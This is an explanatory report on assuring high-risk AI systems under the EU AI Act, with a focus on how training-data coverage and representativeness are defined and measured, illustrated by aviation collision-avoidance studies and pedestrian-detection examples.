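# Data Coverage and Cybersecurity Standards in the Assurance of High-Risk AI Systems

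## What it means to assure a high-risk AI system

Assuring a system means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that it is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades for aircraft, railways, medical devices and chemical plants, mostly with machinery and software whose behaviour somebody had designed step by step. Many of these systems now contain machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples. Such a model can recognise a pedestrian although nobody has written a rule for doing so. Assurance then depends heavily on the examples, which may omit conditions the system later encounters, and on security measures that may follow standards older than the known attacks on learned models.

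### Which systems count as high-risk

A high-risk AI system is, loosely, one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or rights. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, defines the term in law in Article 6, under which a system can qualify in two ways.

The first route is through product safety law and has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU legislation listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That legislation must also require a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check involving an outside body before the product goes on sale. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons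 or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

That second test can cover systems built for purposes other than safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a model that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save fuel, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire.

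Examples from the four sectors that matter most here:

- **Road vehicles:** lane assistance. A carmaker may offer it as a convenience, but a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, then brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety, so this example from the May draft seems to survive.
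- **Aviation:** a learned subsystem that works during takeoff, the case that Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, work through. It would qualify if its failure could endanger the people on board.
- **Medicine:** AI in robot-assisted surgery, which appears among the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.
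- **Industrial plant:** a system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, again from the Commission's draft.

Under the second route, a system can qualify as high-risk without being part of a regulated product if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list spans eight areas, including hiring, policing and access to credit. In the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, the entry closest to industrial safety covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

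The two routes treat security tools differently. Under a recital of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. For regulated products, however, the European Commission interprets the law to mean that an AI component that defends against intruders can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The same intrusion detector could therefore be high-risk in a product but not in a waterworks.

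A system is classified as high-risk based on the harm its failure would cause, regardless of how well it works. A lane-assistance model with an excellent record is legally as high-risk as one with a poor record. The rules that follow from the classification vary by sector. For cars, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery, the Act mostly classifies the systems and leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's law.

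### Testing, certification and compliance

People often use "assured" as if it meant tested, certified or legal. The gas-shutdown system shows how far these can come apart.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. If the makers simulate 500 methane leaks and the system orders a shutdown each time, that is good evidence that it will handle similar methane leaks. Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product meets stated requirements. Legal compliance means that the maker has carried out every duty the law imposes, including documentation, so a detector that works well can still fail on compliance because a required file is missing.

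In EU product law, conformity assessment is the process in which a manufacturer shows whether a product fulfils the requirements specified for it. The assessment is limited to those requirements, so a gas detector can pass it and still miss a hydrogen leak if none of them covers hydrogen.

The depth of the check also varies. EU law has eight main assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. The others involve an outside examiner, usually a "notified body", though in some variants the examiner checks only production, not design. A high-risk classification does not by itself require an outside examiner. Where a sector's law allows manufacturers to assess their own products if they follow the official standards, the European Parliament and Council kept that option in the July amendment, provided that the standards applied also cover all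 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Assuring this detector means justifying the claim that it is acceptably safe and secure in this plant. Test results and certificates are evidence, but engineers must also explain how they support the claim and address reasons for doubt, including hydrogen. The written result is called an assurance case. Because the claim is about a stated use, it must be justified again if the detector moves to a different plant, even if every certificate remains valid.

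### Why a learned model breaks the link to its requirements

Conventional safety engineering starts from written requirements. For example, a robot may have to stop when a person enters its cell through an entrance guarded by a light curtain. Engineers split this requirement into smaller ones (detect a broken beam, cut the power, stay off until someone resets the system), write code for each, and record which code and tests belong to each requirement. A reviewer can follow that record from requirements to code to find omissions, and from code back to requirements to find code that has no requirement and needs to be explained or removed.

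A camera and a learned model that detects people, another of the Commission's examples, could replace the light curtain. The top requirement would be the same, but the step below it would be harder to write because nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixels. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022), a review from a French industrial research programme, describes two obstacles. The surroundings are often too complex to reduce to a clear set of possible inputs. Developers also no longer code the relation between input and output. They supply examples of both, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. No single number corresponds to "stop for someone who is kneeling", so a reviewer can read the top requirement and the tests,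 but not the steps between them.

Mattioli and colleagues suggest treating the data as detailed requirements. This makes sense because a thousand images labelled "person" specify, by example, what the system has to recognise. If a kind of image is missing, so is a requirement, and the gap is hard to spot. A reviewer can read a forty-page specification and notice that it omits kneeling people, but nobody reads a million images that way. The trained model will still produce an output for a kneeling worker, even if its training data included no kneeling people.

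Some of the traceability can be recovered at the level of the dataset. In their scheme, engineers write requirements for the data alongside requirements for the model, such as performance targets with tolerances and the expected response to deliberate attacks. Each requirement on the larger subsystem should then lead to a data requirement, a model requirement, or both. The scheme helps only if the data meet the requirements written for them. At a minimum, verification under the scheme requires that training and testing data cover all relevant operating conditions.

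### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts, and the legal definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* follow this practice. Developers use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained model and to tune the settings that training does not adjust, partly to prevent overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. They use testing data to evaluate the system independently and confirm that it performs as expected before it goes on the market.

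"Validation" can mislead readers from safety engineering, where it means checking that a whole system does its job in its intended environment. In machine learning, the word refers to tuning a model on a validation set, which does not check this.

A test set described as "independent" can still have the same gaps as the training data, because all three parts usually come from one pool of collected data. The model has not seen the test images, so a good score shows that it has learned more than its training examples. But if the pool contains no night images, neither does the test set, and the score does not measure how well the model works at night.

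### The operational design domain

Whether night conditions matter depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as speed, weather or patient type, for which its makers designed it. The term comes from the car industry. In aviation, Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD through parameters and their permitted ranges. These include conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature or wind, as well as its operation, such as altitude, and its health, such as whether the system must cope with a failed sensor.

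In their takeoff example, the specification covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They suppose that there are too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The gap in the data becomes a boundary of the model's operational design domain (ODD), which seems the honest way to treat it. But Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lies a few metres below sea level, so something other than the model would have to handle takeoffs there.

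Heavy cargo aircraft also complicate the example, because they often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and the real upper limit might be Mach 0.5. A missed requirement will come to light once a cargo aircraft flies with the system. The same oversight can occur in conventional software, but with a learned model it also leaves a gap in the data, because nobody collects data on takeoffs at Mach 0.45 for an ODD that ends at Mach 0.4.

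Worse, an ODD can omit a relevant parameter entirely. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the missing parameter were included. For example, if an ODD specifies only speed and altitude, a takeoff with ice on the wings would count as novelty when both are within the permitted ranges. Collecting more data within those ranges would not reveal the omission.

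### The threat model

An ODD describes conditions that arise without anyone intending harm. Security needs a threat model, which states who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they want. Bad weather may happen to expose a weakness in a car's pedestrian detector, but an attacker can search for one. The European Parliament and Council count vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks specific to AI, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness.

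Designers choose defences against the threats described in their threat model. For the gas-shutdown system, one threat model might describe a criminal outside the company who gets into the plant's network and wants a ransom. Passwords, software updates and a separate control network are sensible defences against this attack. Another might describe a contractor who supplies the sensor recordings used to train the system and has a reason to alter them. Passwords do little to stop him because he has legitimate access to the recordings. If the designers never consider such a contractor, the plant can carry out its security plan perfectly and still have no defence against him.

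### Laws, standards and guidance

Requirements for manufacturers come from several kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. The AI Act is a law, so it is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for products.

A standard is a technical document in which an industry or standards body sets out an agreed way of doing something, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The EU cites harmonised standards in its Official Journal, and a manufacturer who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the corresponding legal requirement as met unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports one such standard for high-risk AI so far. It covers quality management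 in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development.

Guidance gives its publisher's interpretation of the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance can also become outdated quickly. The Commission's May 2026 draft explained the term "safety component", and by July the legislature had amended the definition.

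### Two inferences

Much assurance of learned systems relies on two inferences. The first is that a model is safe within its operating conditions if its training and test data cover them. The second is that a system is secure if it meets a security standard.

Few engineers would say outright that data coverage is enough to assure a high-risk AI system, or that meeting general cybersecurity standards is enough to show it is secure, but both assumptions influence assurance in practice. The coverage that Mattioli and colleagues ask for as a minimum can easily become the whole assurance argument. The second assumption has a legal counterpart. Since July 2026, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

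Data coverage and cybersecurity standards belong together because both rely on choices that people make in advance. Developers choose data for the conditions they expect, and security engineers choose controls for the attackers they expect. The dataset and the list of controls then stay the same after approval, even when circumstances change, such as when a plant switches to another gas or somebody publishes a new way to fool a detector.

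## What data coverage is and how it is measured

Data coverage is the degree to which a dataset contains the conditions in a system's operational design domain (ODD). It has two parts, completeness and representativeness. A dataset is complete if every relevant condition, or combination of conditions, appears in it at least once, and representative if conditions appear in the proportions expected in use. For example, if a car with a pedestrian detector will do 30% of its driving at night, a training set of a million images with only one night scene is complete with respect to day and night but far from representative.

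The proportions of different cases in test data affect the measured accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Both datasets are complete in that they include both animals, but neither gives the right figure for Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the model's accuracy would be about 90.7%.

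They could have corrected it by weighting their results according to the real ratio, but weighting only works for conditions that appear in the data. A tester who has no photographs of dogs has no result for dogs to weight.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a condition occurs in one camera frame per million, a representative sample of 10,000 frames has about a 99% chance of not containing it. Developers who want the condition in their data have to collect examples deliberately, which makes it overrepresented unless they correct for this later.

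### What coverage does not measure

Large datasets can have poor coverage. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for the dataset-checking toolkit DataEval, compares 100,000 images from one afternoon at one place with 5,000 images deliberately collected across different times, sensors and surroundings. The smaller set may cover the operating conditions far better.

Coverage does not measure label quality. Annotators may label night images less carefully than day images, because people are harder to see in them. A night scene in which the annotator overlooked a pedestrian still counts towards coverage, even though it trains the model on an incorrect label.

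Good coverage also does not establish demographic fairness, which concerns how well the system works for each group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that must miss no more than one in 100 million people on a railway track. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often. Testers whose data had exactly the right proportions would not discover this unless they also calculated the failure rate for each group.

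Data coverage is easily confused with neuron coverage, which is the share of a neural network's internal units that a set of test inputs activates. Neuron coverage is analogous to the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. It depends on the model as well as the test inputs, so retraining the model can change it even if the dataset stays the same. Data coverage can be measured without access to the model's internals, which helps customers, such as governments, that buy models without the right to inspect them.

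### Counting combinations

To measure completeness, engineers describe each example by a short list of attributes and count which combinations of values occur. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Here $U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of $t$ attribute values, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the data. With $t=1$ the formula counts single values, with $t=2$ pairs, and with $t=3$ triples.

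Take a small pedestrian dataset with three attributes: light (day or night), weather (dry, rain or fog) and place (junction or mid-block, meaning a stretch of road between junctions). It contains six kinds of scene:

- day, dry, junction
- day, rain, junction
- day, fog, junction
- day, dry, mid-block
- night, dry, junction
- night, rain, junction

| Combination | Possible | Present | Coverage | Missing |
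|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 7 | 7 | 100% | none |
| Light and weather | 6 | 5 | 83% | night with fog |
| Light and place | 4 | 3 | 75% | night with mid-block |
| Weather and place | 6 | 4 | 67% | rain with mid-block, fog with mid-block |
| All pairs | 16 | 12 | 75% | the four above |
| Triples | 12 | 6 | 50% | six |

The same data therefore score 100%, 75% or 50%, depending on $t$. A developer who checked only single values would miss that the dataset has no example of somebody crossing between junctions at night, because night scenes and mid-block scenes each appear separately.

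Two more kinds of scene would cover the four missing pairs. A foggy night at mid-block would cover three of them, and a rainy day at mid-block would cover the fourth. Even then, the full set would cover only 8 of the 12 triples.

An average can be high even when one pair of attributes is badly covered. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore also report the minimum and the share of attribute pairs with every value combination present. Here the minimum is 67%, for weather and place, and the share is zero. All of these figures give missing combinations equal weight, but a safety engineer would probably worry more about missing night with mid-block than fog with mid-block if fog is rare where the car will drive.

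Engineers usually stop at pairs or triples because the number of combinations grows so fast. The number of full combinations is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. Twenty attributes with five values each have 4,750 possible pairs and 142,500 triples, but about 95 trillion full combinations, more than any dataset will contain. This growth is the starting point for *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a framework for measuring operating conditions supported by little data.

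The justification for stopping early comes from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Whether learned models fail in the same pattern has to be tested separately.

Even covering every pair is difficult. The NIST researchers measured nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written by judgement for NASA spacecraft software, and found that some pairs were missing. Manually written tests at Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer, covered on average 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

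A coverage percentage also depends on which combinations the developers treat as valid and which attributes they include. If they decide that fog at mid-block does not matter, pair coverage in the pedestrian example rises from 12 of 16 to 12 of 15, or 80%, with no new images. If everyone in the six scenes wears light clothing and the developers add clothing (light or dark) as a fourth attribute, pair coverage drops from 12 of 16 to 19 of 30, or 63%, although the images are the same. A report of "100% pairwise coverage" is therefore hard to interpret without the list of attributes, their values and the exclusions.

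### Comparing training data with data from use

Another approach avoids listing every possible combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets directly, for example the training data and a sample recorded in use. Call the training data $A$ and the data from use $B$, and let $A^t$ and $B^t$ be the sets of $t$-way combinations found in each. Set-difference coverage, as Cody and colleagues define it, is then

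$$\text{SDCC}^t = \frac{|B^t \setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}$$

The numerator is the number of combinations that occur in use but not in training. Unlike with t-way coverage, a lower value means better coverage. A value of 0 means that training included every combination that occurs in use, and 1 means that it included none.

Suppose the car with the pedestrian detector records three kinds of scene during a trial: a dry day at a junction, a dry night at a junction and a dry night at mid-block. These contain seven different pairs. The training data contains all of them except night with mid-block, so the result is 1/7, or about 0.14.

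The order of the two datasets matters. Swapping them gives the share of training pairs that never appeared in the trial, which is 6 of 12, or 0.5. This could mean that effort was wasted collecting those pairs, but it could just as well mean that the trial was too short to include any rain.

This measure is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a combination is possible, since anything the car records has evidently happened. However, it requires data from use, which developers may not have before they release the system. It also misses any combination absent from both datasets. Kuhn and colleagues mention a small autonomous vehicle whose simulations include snow under cloudy skies and dry weather in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. If the trial data also lack that combination, the set difference can be zero despite the gap.

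Set-difference coverage also ignores how often a combination occurs. A car that encounters the combination of night and mid-block once a year gets the same value, 0.14, as one that encounters it every evening.

### Comparing proportions

To measure representativeness, engineers compare two distributions: the target $P$, which gives the proportions they expect in use, and the observed distribution $Q$, which gives the proportions in the data. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

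$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the developers expect 70% day and 30% night, but their dataset is 95% day and 5% night. Then

$$D_{KL} = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} \approx -0.21 + 0.54 \approx 0.32$$

Nearly all the mismatch comes from the night term, because the share of night conditions in the data is one-sixth of the target share. The divergence is asymmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.20. Putting the target first, as here, penalises conditions that are common in use but scarce in the data, which matter most for coverage.

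Cramér's V starts from the chi-squared statistic. With $n$ examples, $O_i$ of them observed in category $i$, and $p_i$ the expected share of that category,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - n p_i)^2}{n p_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

This is the version of V for comparing one dataset with one target. The day and night example gives

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{0.7} + \frac{0.25^2}{0.3}} \approx 0.55$$

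The two measures differ greatly when a condition is missing from the dataset. If there were no night images, V would rise only from 0.55 to 0.65, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite because the formula would divide by zero. Analysts avoid this by giving empty categories a tiny artificial share. The divergence is about 3.5 with a share of one in a million and about 5.6 with one in a billion, so a large KL value may depend heavily on an arbitrary constant.

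V is useful because the chi-squared test rejects almost any large dataset. The test checks whether the data could plausibly be a random draw from exactly the target distribution, and real data never match a target exactly. For a given deviation, $\chi^2$ grows in proportion to $n$, so even a deviation too small to matter eventually leads to rejection.

For example, suppose a dataset is 69% day and 31% night, against a target of 70% and 30%. With two categories and the usual 5% significance level, a dataset fails the test when $\chi^2$ exceeds 3.84. This dataset passes with 1,000 images, where $\chi^2$ is about 0.5, but fails with 10,000 images in the same proportions, where $\chi^2$ is about 4.8. V is about 0.02 in both cases, since dividing by $n$ removes the effect of sample size.

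### Two studies of aircraft collision avoidance

A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published two studies in 2026 that applied these ideas to aircraft collision avoidance, one on completeness and one on representativeness. Europe's aviation regulator expects evidence of both.

In the first, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked with VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divided its five inputs into bins:

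- relative altitude: 100 bins, each slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320
- the aircraft's own vertical speed: 32 bins
- the other aircraft's vertical speed: 32 bins
- seconds until the closest approach: 60 bins
- the previous advisory: 9 bins

Multiplied together, these make 55,296,000 cells. The team then reduced the last advisory to one bin, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. This left 192,000 cells.

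Physics removed many more. Two aircraft with a large vertical gap and only a few seconds left cannot collide. The team treated a vertical gap of 100 feet as the threshold for a near collision and assumed that the gap could close by at most 3,200 feet per minute. With $\tau$ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

$$h_{max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right) \text{ feet}$$

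can still become dangerous. At 10 seconds, that is about 630 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. Of the 192,000 cells, 76,416 remained.

The team had 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data from earlier work, which covered 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Before the team applied the physical constraints, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. Coverage fell because the team considered more than two-thirds of the cells containing data irrelevant. The low result is not surprising, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of empty cells is more useful than the percentage because engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios.

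The team says that its reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. That seems right for the altitude bound as long as the other aircraft flies level, but real aircraft climb and descend. If the team had kept all 32 bins for the other aircraft's vertical speed, the same data would have covered about 0.1% of the space before the physical constraints were applied. The case for removing aircraft that are moving apart looks weaker than the one for the altitude bound, since a pilot can reverse a climb.

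A cell counts as covered once one data point falls into it, regardless of what advice the system gave there. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The second study, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked representativeness for the vertical system and a horizontal counterpart. It also describes 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, apparently the same ones for the vertical system. The team compared each input separately with a target distribution. These are some of the results:

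| Input | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

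For relative altitude, the data filled 89.65% of the bins but still failed on KL divergence, for which the team had set a failure threshold of 0.5. Most of the simulated encounters had altitude differences below 500 feet, whereas the target distribution spread them much more widely, across 2,800 feet in each direction. Most bins therefore had at least one data point, but many had far too few to match the target.

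Data that filled about 90% of the altitude bins in the first study filled under 3% of the cells when altitude, vertical speed and time were combined. The ranges and bins differ somewhat between the studies, but not by enough to explain this gap. Checking inputs one at a time is also a weak test of representativeness. Suppose day and night should be equally common, dry and wet conditions should be too, and weather should be independent of time of day. A dataset made up half of dry days and half of wet nights meets the targets for each input but lacks two of the four combinations, wet days and dry nights.

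The chi-squared test failed in the way described above. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost exactly, for every number of bins the team tried. The team therefore used KL divergence and Cramér's V instead.

The verdicts warrant caution because the thresholds are the authors' own guidance values, adapted from general statistical conventions, and the regulator sets none. The thresholds can also give different verdicts on the same data. The day and night example above would rate as "poor" for its divergence of 0.32 and as a "fail" for its V of 0.55.

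More importantly, the team assumed the target distributions from expert knowledge instead of deriving them from recorded flights. It acknowledges that realistic encounters cluster around small altitude differences, so altitude may have failed partly because the target was too broad. Empty bins also inflated the divergence. The team's procedure requires data in every bin before the divergence is considered, so altitude would have failed at that earlier step.

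The published values of V also seem not to match the paper's printed formula. That formula divides $\chi^2$ by the sample size alone, but according to the paper's discussion, the team also divided by the degrees of freedom, which is 99 for 100 bins. For small deviations, the printed formula should give a V close to $\sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$, which is about 0.22 for distance to the other aircraft. The published value is 0.02, about a tenth of that, as expected if the team also divided $\chi^2$ by 99. If they did, the printed formula would give a V of about 1.7 for altitude, and the rating would change from "good" to "fail". This does not affect the main finding that filled bins and matching proportions are different things, but the reported disagreement between the two measures on altitude may come from how the team scaled V.

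### Where the expected proportions come from

Representativeness depends on a target that someone has to supply. Stefani and colleagues propose basing it on real-world data where possible, then on reference simulations, then on a physically reasonable assumption, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, engineers should flag the parameter as undefined. Their own case study had to rely on the lower-ranked sources.

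Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, wants developers to model the whole ODD as probabilities. They would start with a structured list of everything that can occur, such as types of track, signals and weather, then assign a probability to each resulting class of situation. In the cats-and-dogs example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, a black dog should appear in 1/7 of the test images.

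A railway or a road involves too many combinations of values for anyone to write down each probability by hand. Wiesbrock proposes specifying how common each value is on its own, describing the dependencies as functions (for example, lower temperatures make snow more likely), and using algorithms to calculate the joint distribution. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. Unlike the DLR team's input-by-input comparison, such a model accounts for combinations, and testers can draw test cases from it or use it to re-weight existing results.

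Wiesbrock also suggests splitting each class of conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two samples from it. By this rule, "fog" is too coarse if the detector works in mist but not in dense fog. He concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. The altitude result is a reason for some caution about that claim, because a poor approximation can make reasonable data look unrepresentative and could also make poor data look adequate.

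His approach conflicts with the DLR team's first study on how to use a limited testing budget. The study requires data for every remaining cell, however improbable. Wiesbrock objects that selecting combinations this way ignores how often they occur, so the measured accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in use. A developer who wants to estimate accuracy in ordinary operation needs test data in which combinations occur as often as they do in use, while one looking for untested cases also needs data for the improbable cells.

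### Measures that do not need a list of attributes

All the measures so far require someone to list the attributes first. That is manageable for collision avoidance, which has five numerical inputs, but a photograph of a street has no obvious list. Light, weather and place are easy to name, but few people would think of the way a pushchair hides the legs of the person pushing it.

Geometric measures treat each example as a point in a space and measure coverage by the region the points occupy. The simplest uses the convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would form if stretched tightly around all the points. The hull is easy to understand, but it counts everything inside it as covered, including large regions with no data. For example, the hull of a dataset of clear days and foggy nights might include foggy days, even if the dataset contains no examples of them.

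Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also from DLR, measured how serious this problem can be in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They excluded a region of flight conditions from their collision-avoidance data and then checked points from inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of those points.

A second geometric measure draws a sphere around each example and counts the space inside the spheres as covered. It does not count gaps in the data as covered, but the result depends heavily on the radius. Where the spheres overlap, the same space can count more than once, so coverage can exceed 100%.

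Density-based measures estimate how dense the data are at each point, usually by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every example and combining the bumps. They can find thinly populated regions that a hull would hide. Low density can mean either a gap in the data or a condition that is also rare in use, and telling the two apart again requires a target distribution. Kernels that are too wide blur over small gaps, while kernels that are too narrow leave gaps between neighbouring examples.

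Christensen and colleagues use kernels for something more ambitious, which is to derive the ODD itself from data. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a kernel $\alpha_i$ with values between 0 and 1, and the combined score of a new condition $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

This method counts a condition as part of the operational design domain (ODD) if its score exceeds a threshold. It wrongly accepted 4.2% of the points in the excluded region, compared with 54.7% for the hull. Its error rate fell to 0.55% after the team supplied the excluded records as counterexamples.

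However, the method rejects many valid conditions, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD. When the team compared the derived ODD with the known one, over 99% of the conditions the method accepted were valid, but at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

A derived ODD describes the conditions that the data cover, which may not be the conditions in which the system is safe. If a dangerous condition is in the recordings, it ends up inside the ODD. Measuring coverage also becomes circular if developers derive the ODD from their data and then check how well the same data cover it, because the result will be good more or less by construction. In the takeoff example of Kaakai and colleagues, a lack of recordings from below sea level led to a narrower ODD, but the process at least began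 with an independent statement of what the aircraft had to do.

For images, distance between raw pixels is of little use, because two photographs of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel. Embedding-based measures first pass each image through a trained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images should end up close together. DataEval offers two ways to find isolated images among the results. The first uses a fixed radius. With $n$ images, embeddings of $d$ numbers and a required $k$ neighbours,

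$$r = \left( \frac{2k}{n V_d} \right)^{1/d}$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A ball of radius $r$ is just big enough to hold $2k$ images if all $n$ were spread evenly over a space of volume 1. An image with fewer than $k$ neighbours inside its ball counts as uncovered. Real embeddings are almost never spread evenly, so the toolkit also has an adaptive version that ranks images by the distance to their $k$-th neighbour and marks a chosen percentage of the most isolated ones.

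The adaptive version cannot measure a dataset's coverage in absolute terms. When set to 1%, it marks 1,000 of 100,000 images as uncovered, however good or bad the dataset is. Both versions also have a more serious limitation, which is that they only examine images already in the dataset. If a dataset contains no night scenes, neither version detects the gap, because there is no isolated night image to mark.

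DataEval gives an example of this: a set of vehicle images from urban, suburban and rural roads, all in daylight and with the same sensor. Each group can look well populated although night and bad weather are absent. The toolkit therefore has a further score, which it calls completeness, in a different sense from the one used here. It measures how many of the embedding's dimensions the images really use:

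$$\text{completeness} = \frac{e^{H}}{d}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i$$

Here $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the images' total variation that lies along direction $i$. The score is $1/d$ if all the variation lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all $d$ directions. A low score suggests that the images are too alike, but it does not show which condition is missing.

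The measurement also depends on the network that produces the embeddings. If the network places an image of a pedestrian in dark clothing close to one of an empty pavement, the measurement treats the two as nearly the same. The network may also have learned biases from its training data that make some groups of people look more alike than they are.

Some researchers combine both approaches. Cody and colleagues described images of handwritten digits, some of them rotated, by four attributes. Three were easy to name: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, and how much ink it has. For the fourth, they compressed the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, and divided the space of those numbers into 25 regions. They needed this fourth attribute because loops and ink barely change when a digit is rotated. Without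 it, differences in coverage bore no relation to the model's errors.

However, such a region is identified only by a number. If region 17 contains few or no images, someone still has to look at the images around it to work out what kind to collect.

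## How gaps in training data lead to failures

A gap in the training data causes harm only if the system encounters the missing condition in use and gives a wrong output that nothing else corrects in time. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can lead to wrong outputs in several ways, and collecting more data prevents only some of them.

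### From a gap to a wrong output

The simplest case is a condition that never appears in the data. Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error on the examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference. If no example shows a night scene, no term in the sum depends on what the model does at night. Two models can have the same training error even though one detects pedestrians in the dark and the other misses them all, and the algorithm has no basis for selecting the better one. The model's output often doesn't reveal the problem either. A classifier for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians typically assigns those three classes probabilities that add up to 100% whatever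 the image contains, so it can give 95% to the wrong class for an object unlike anything in its training data.

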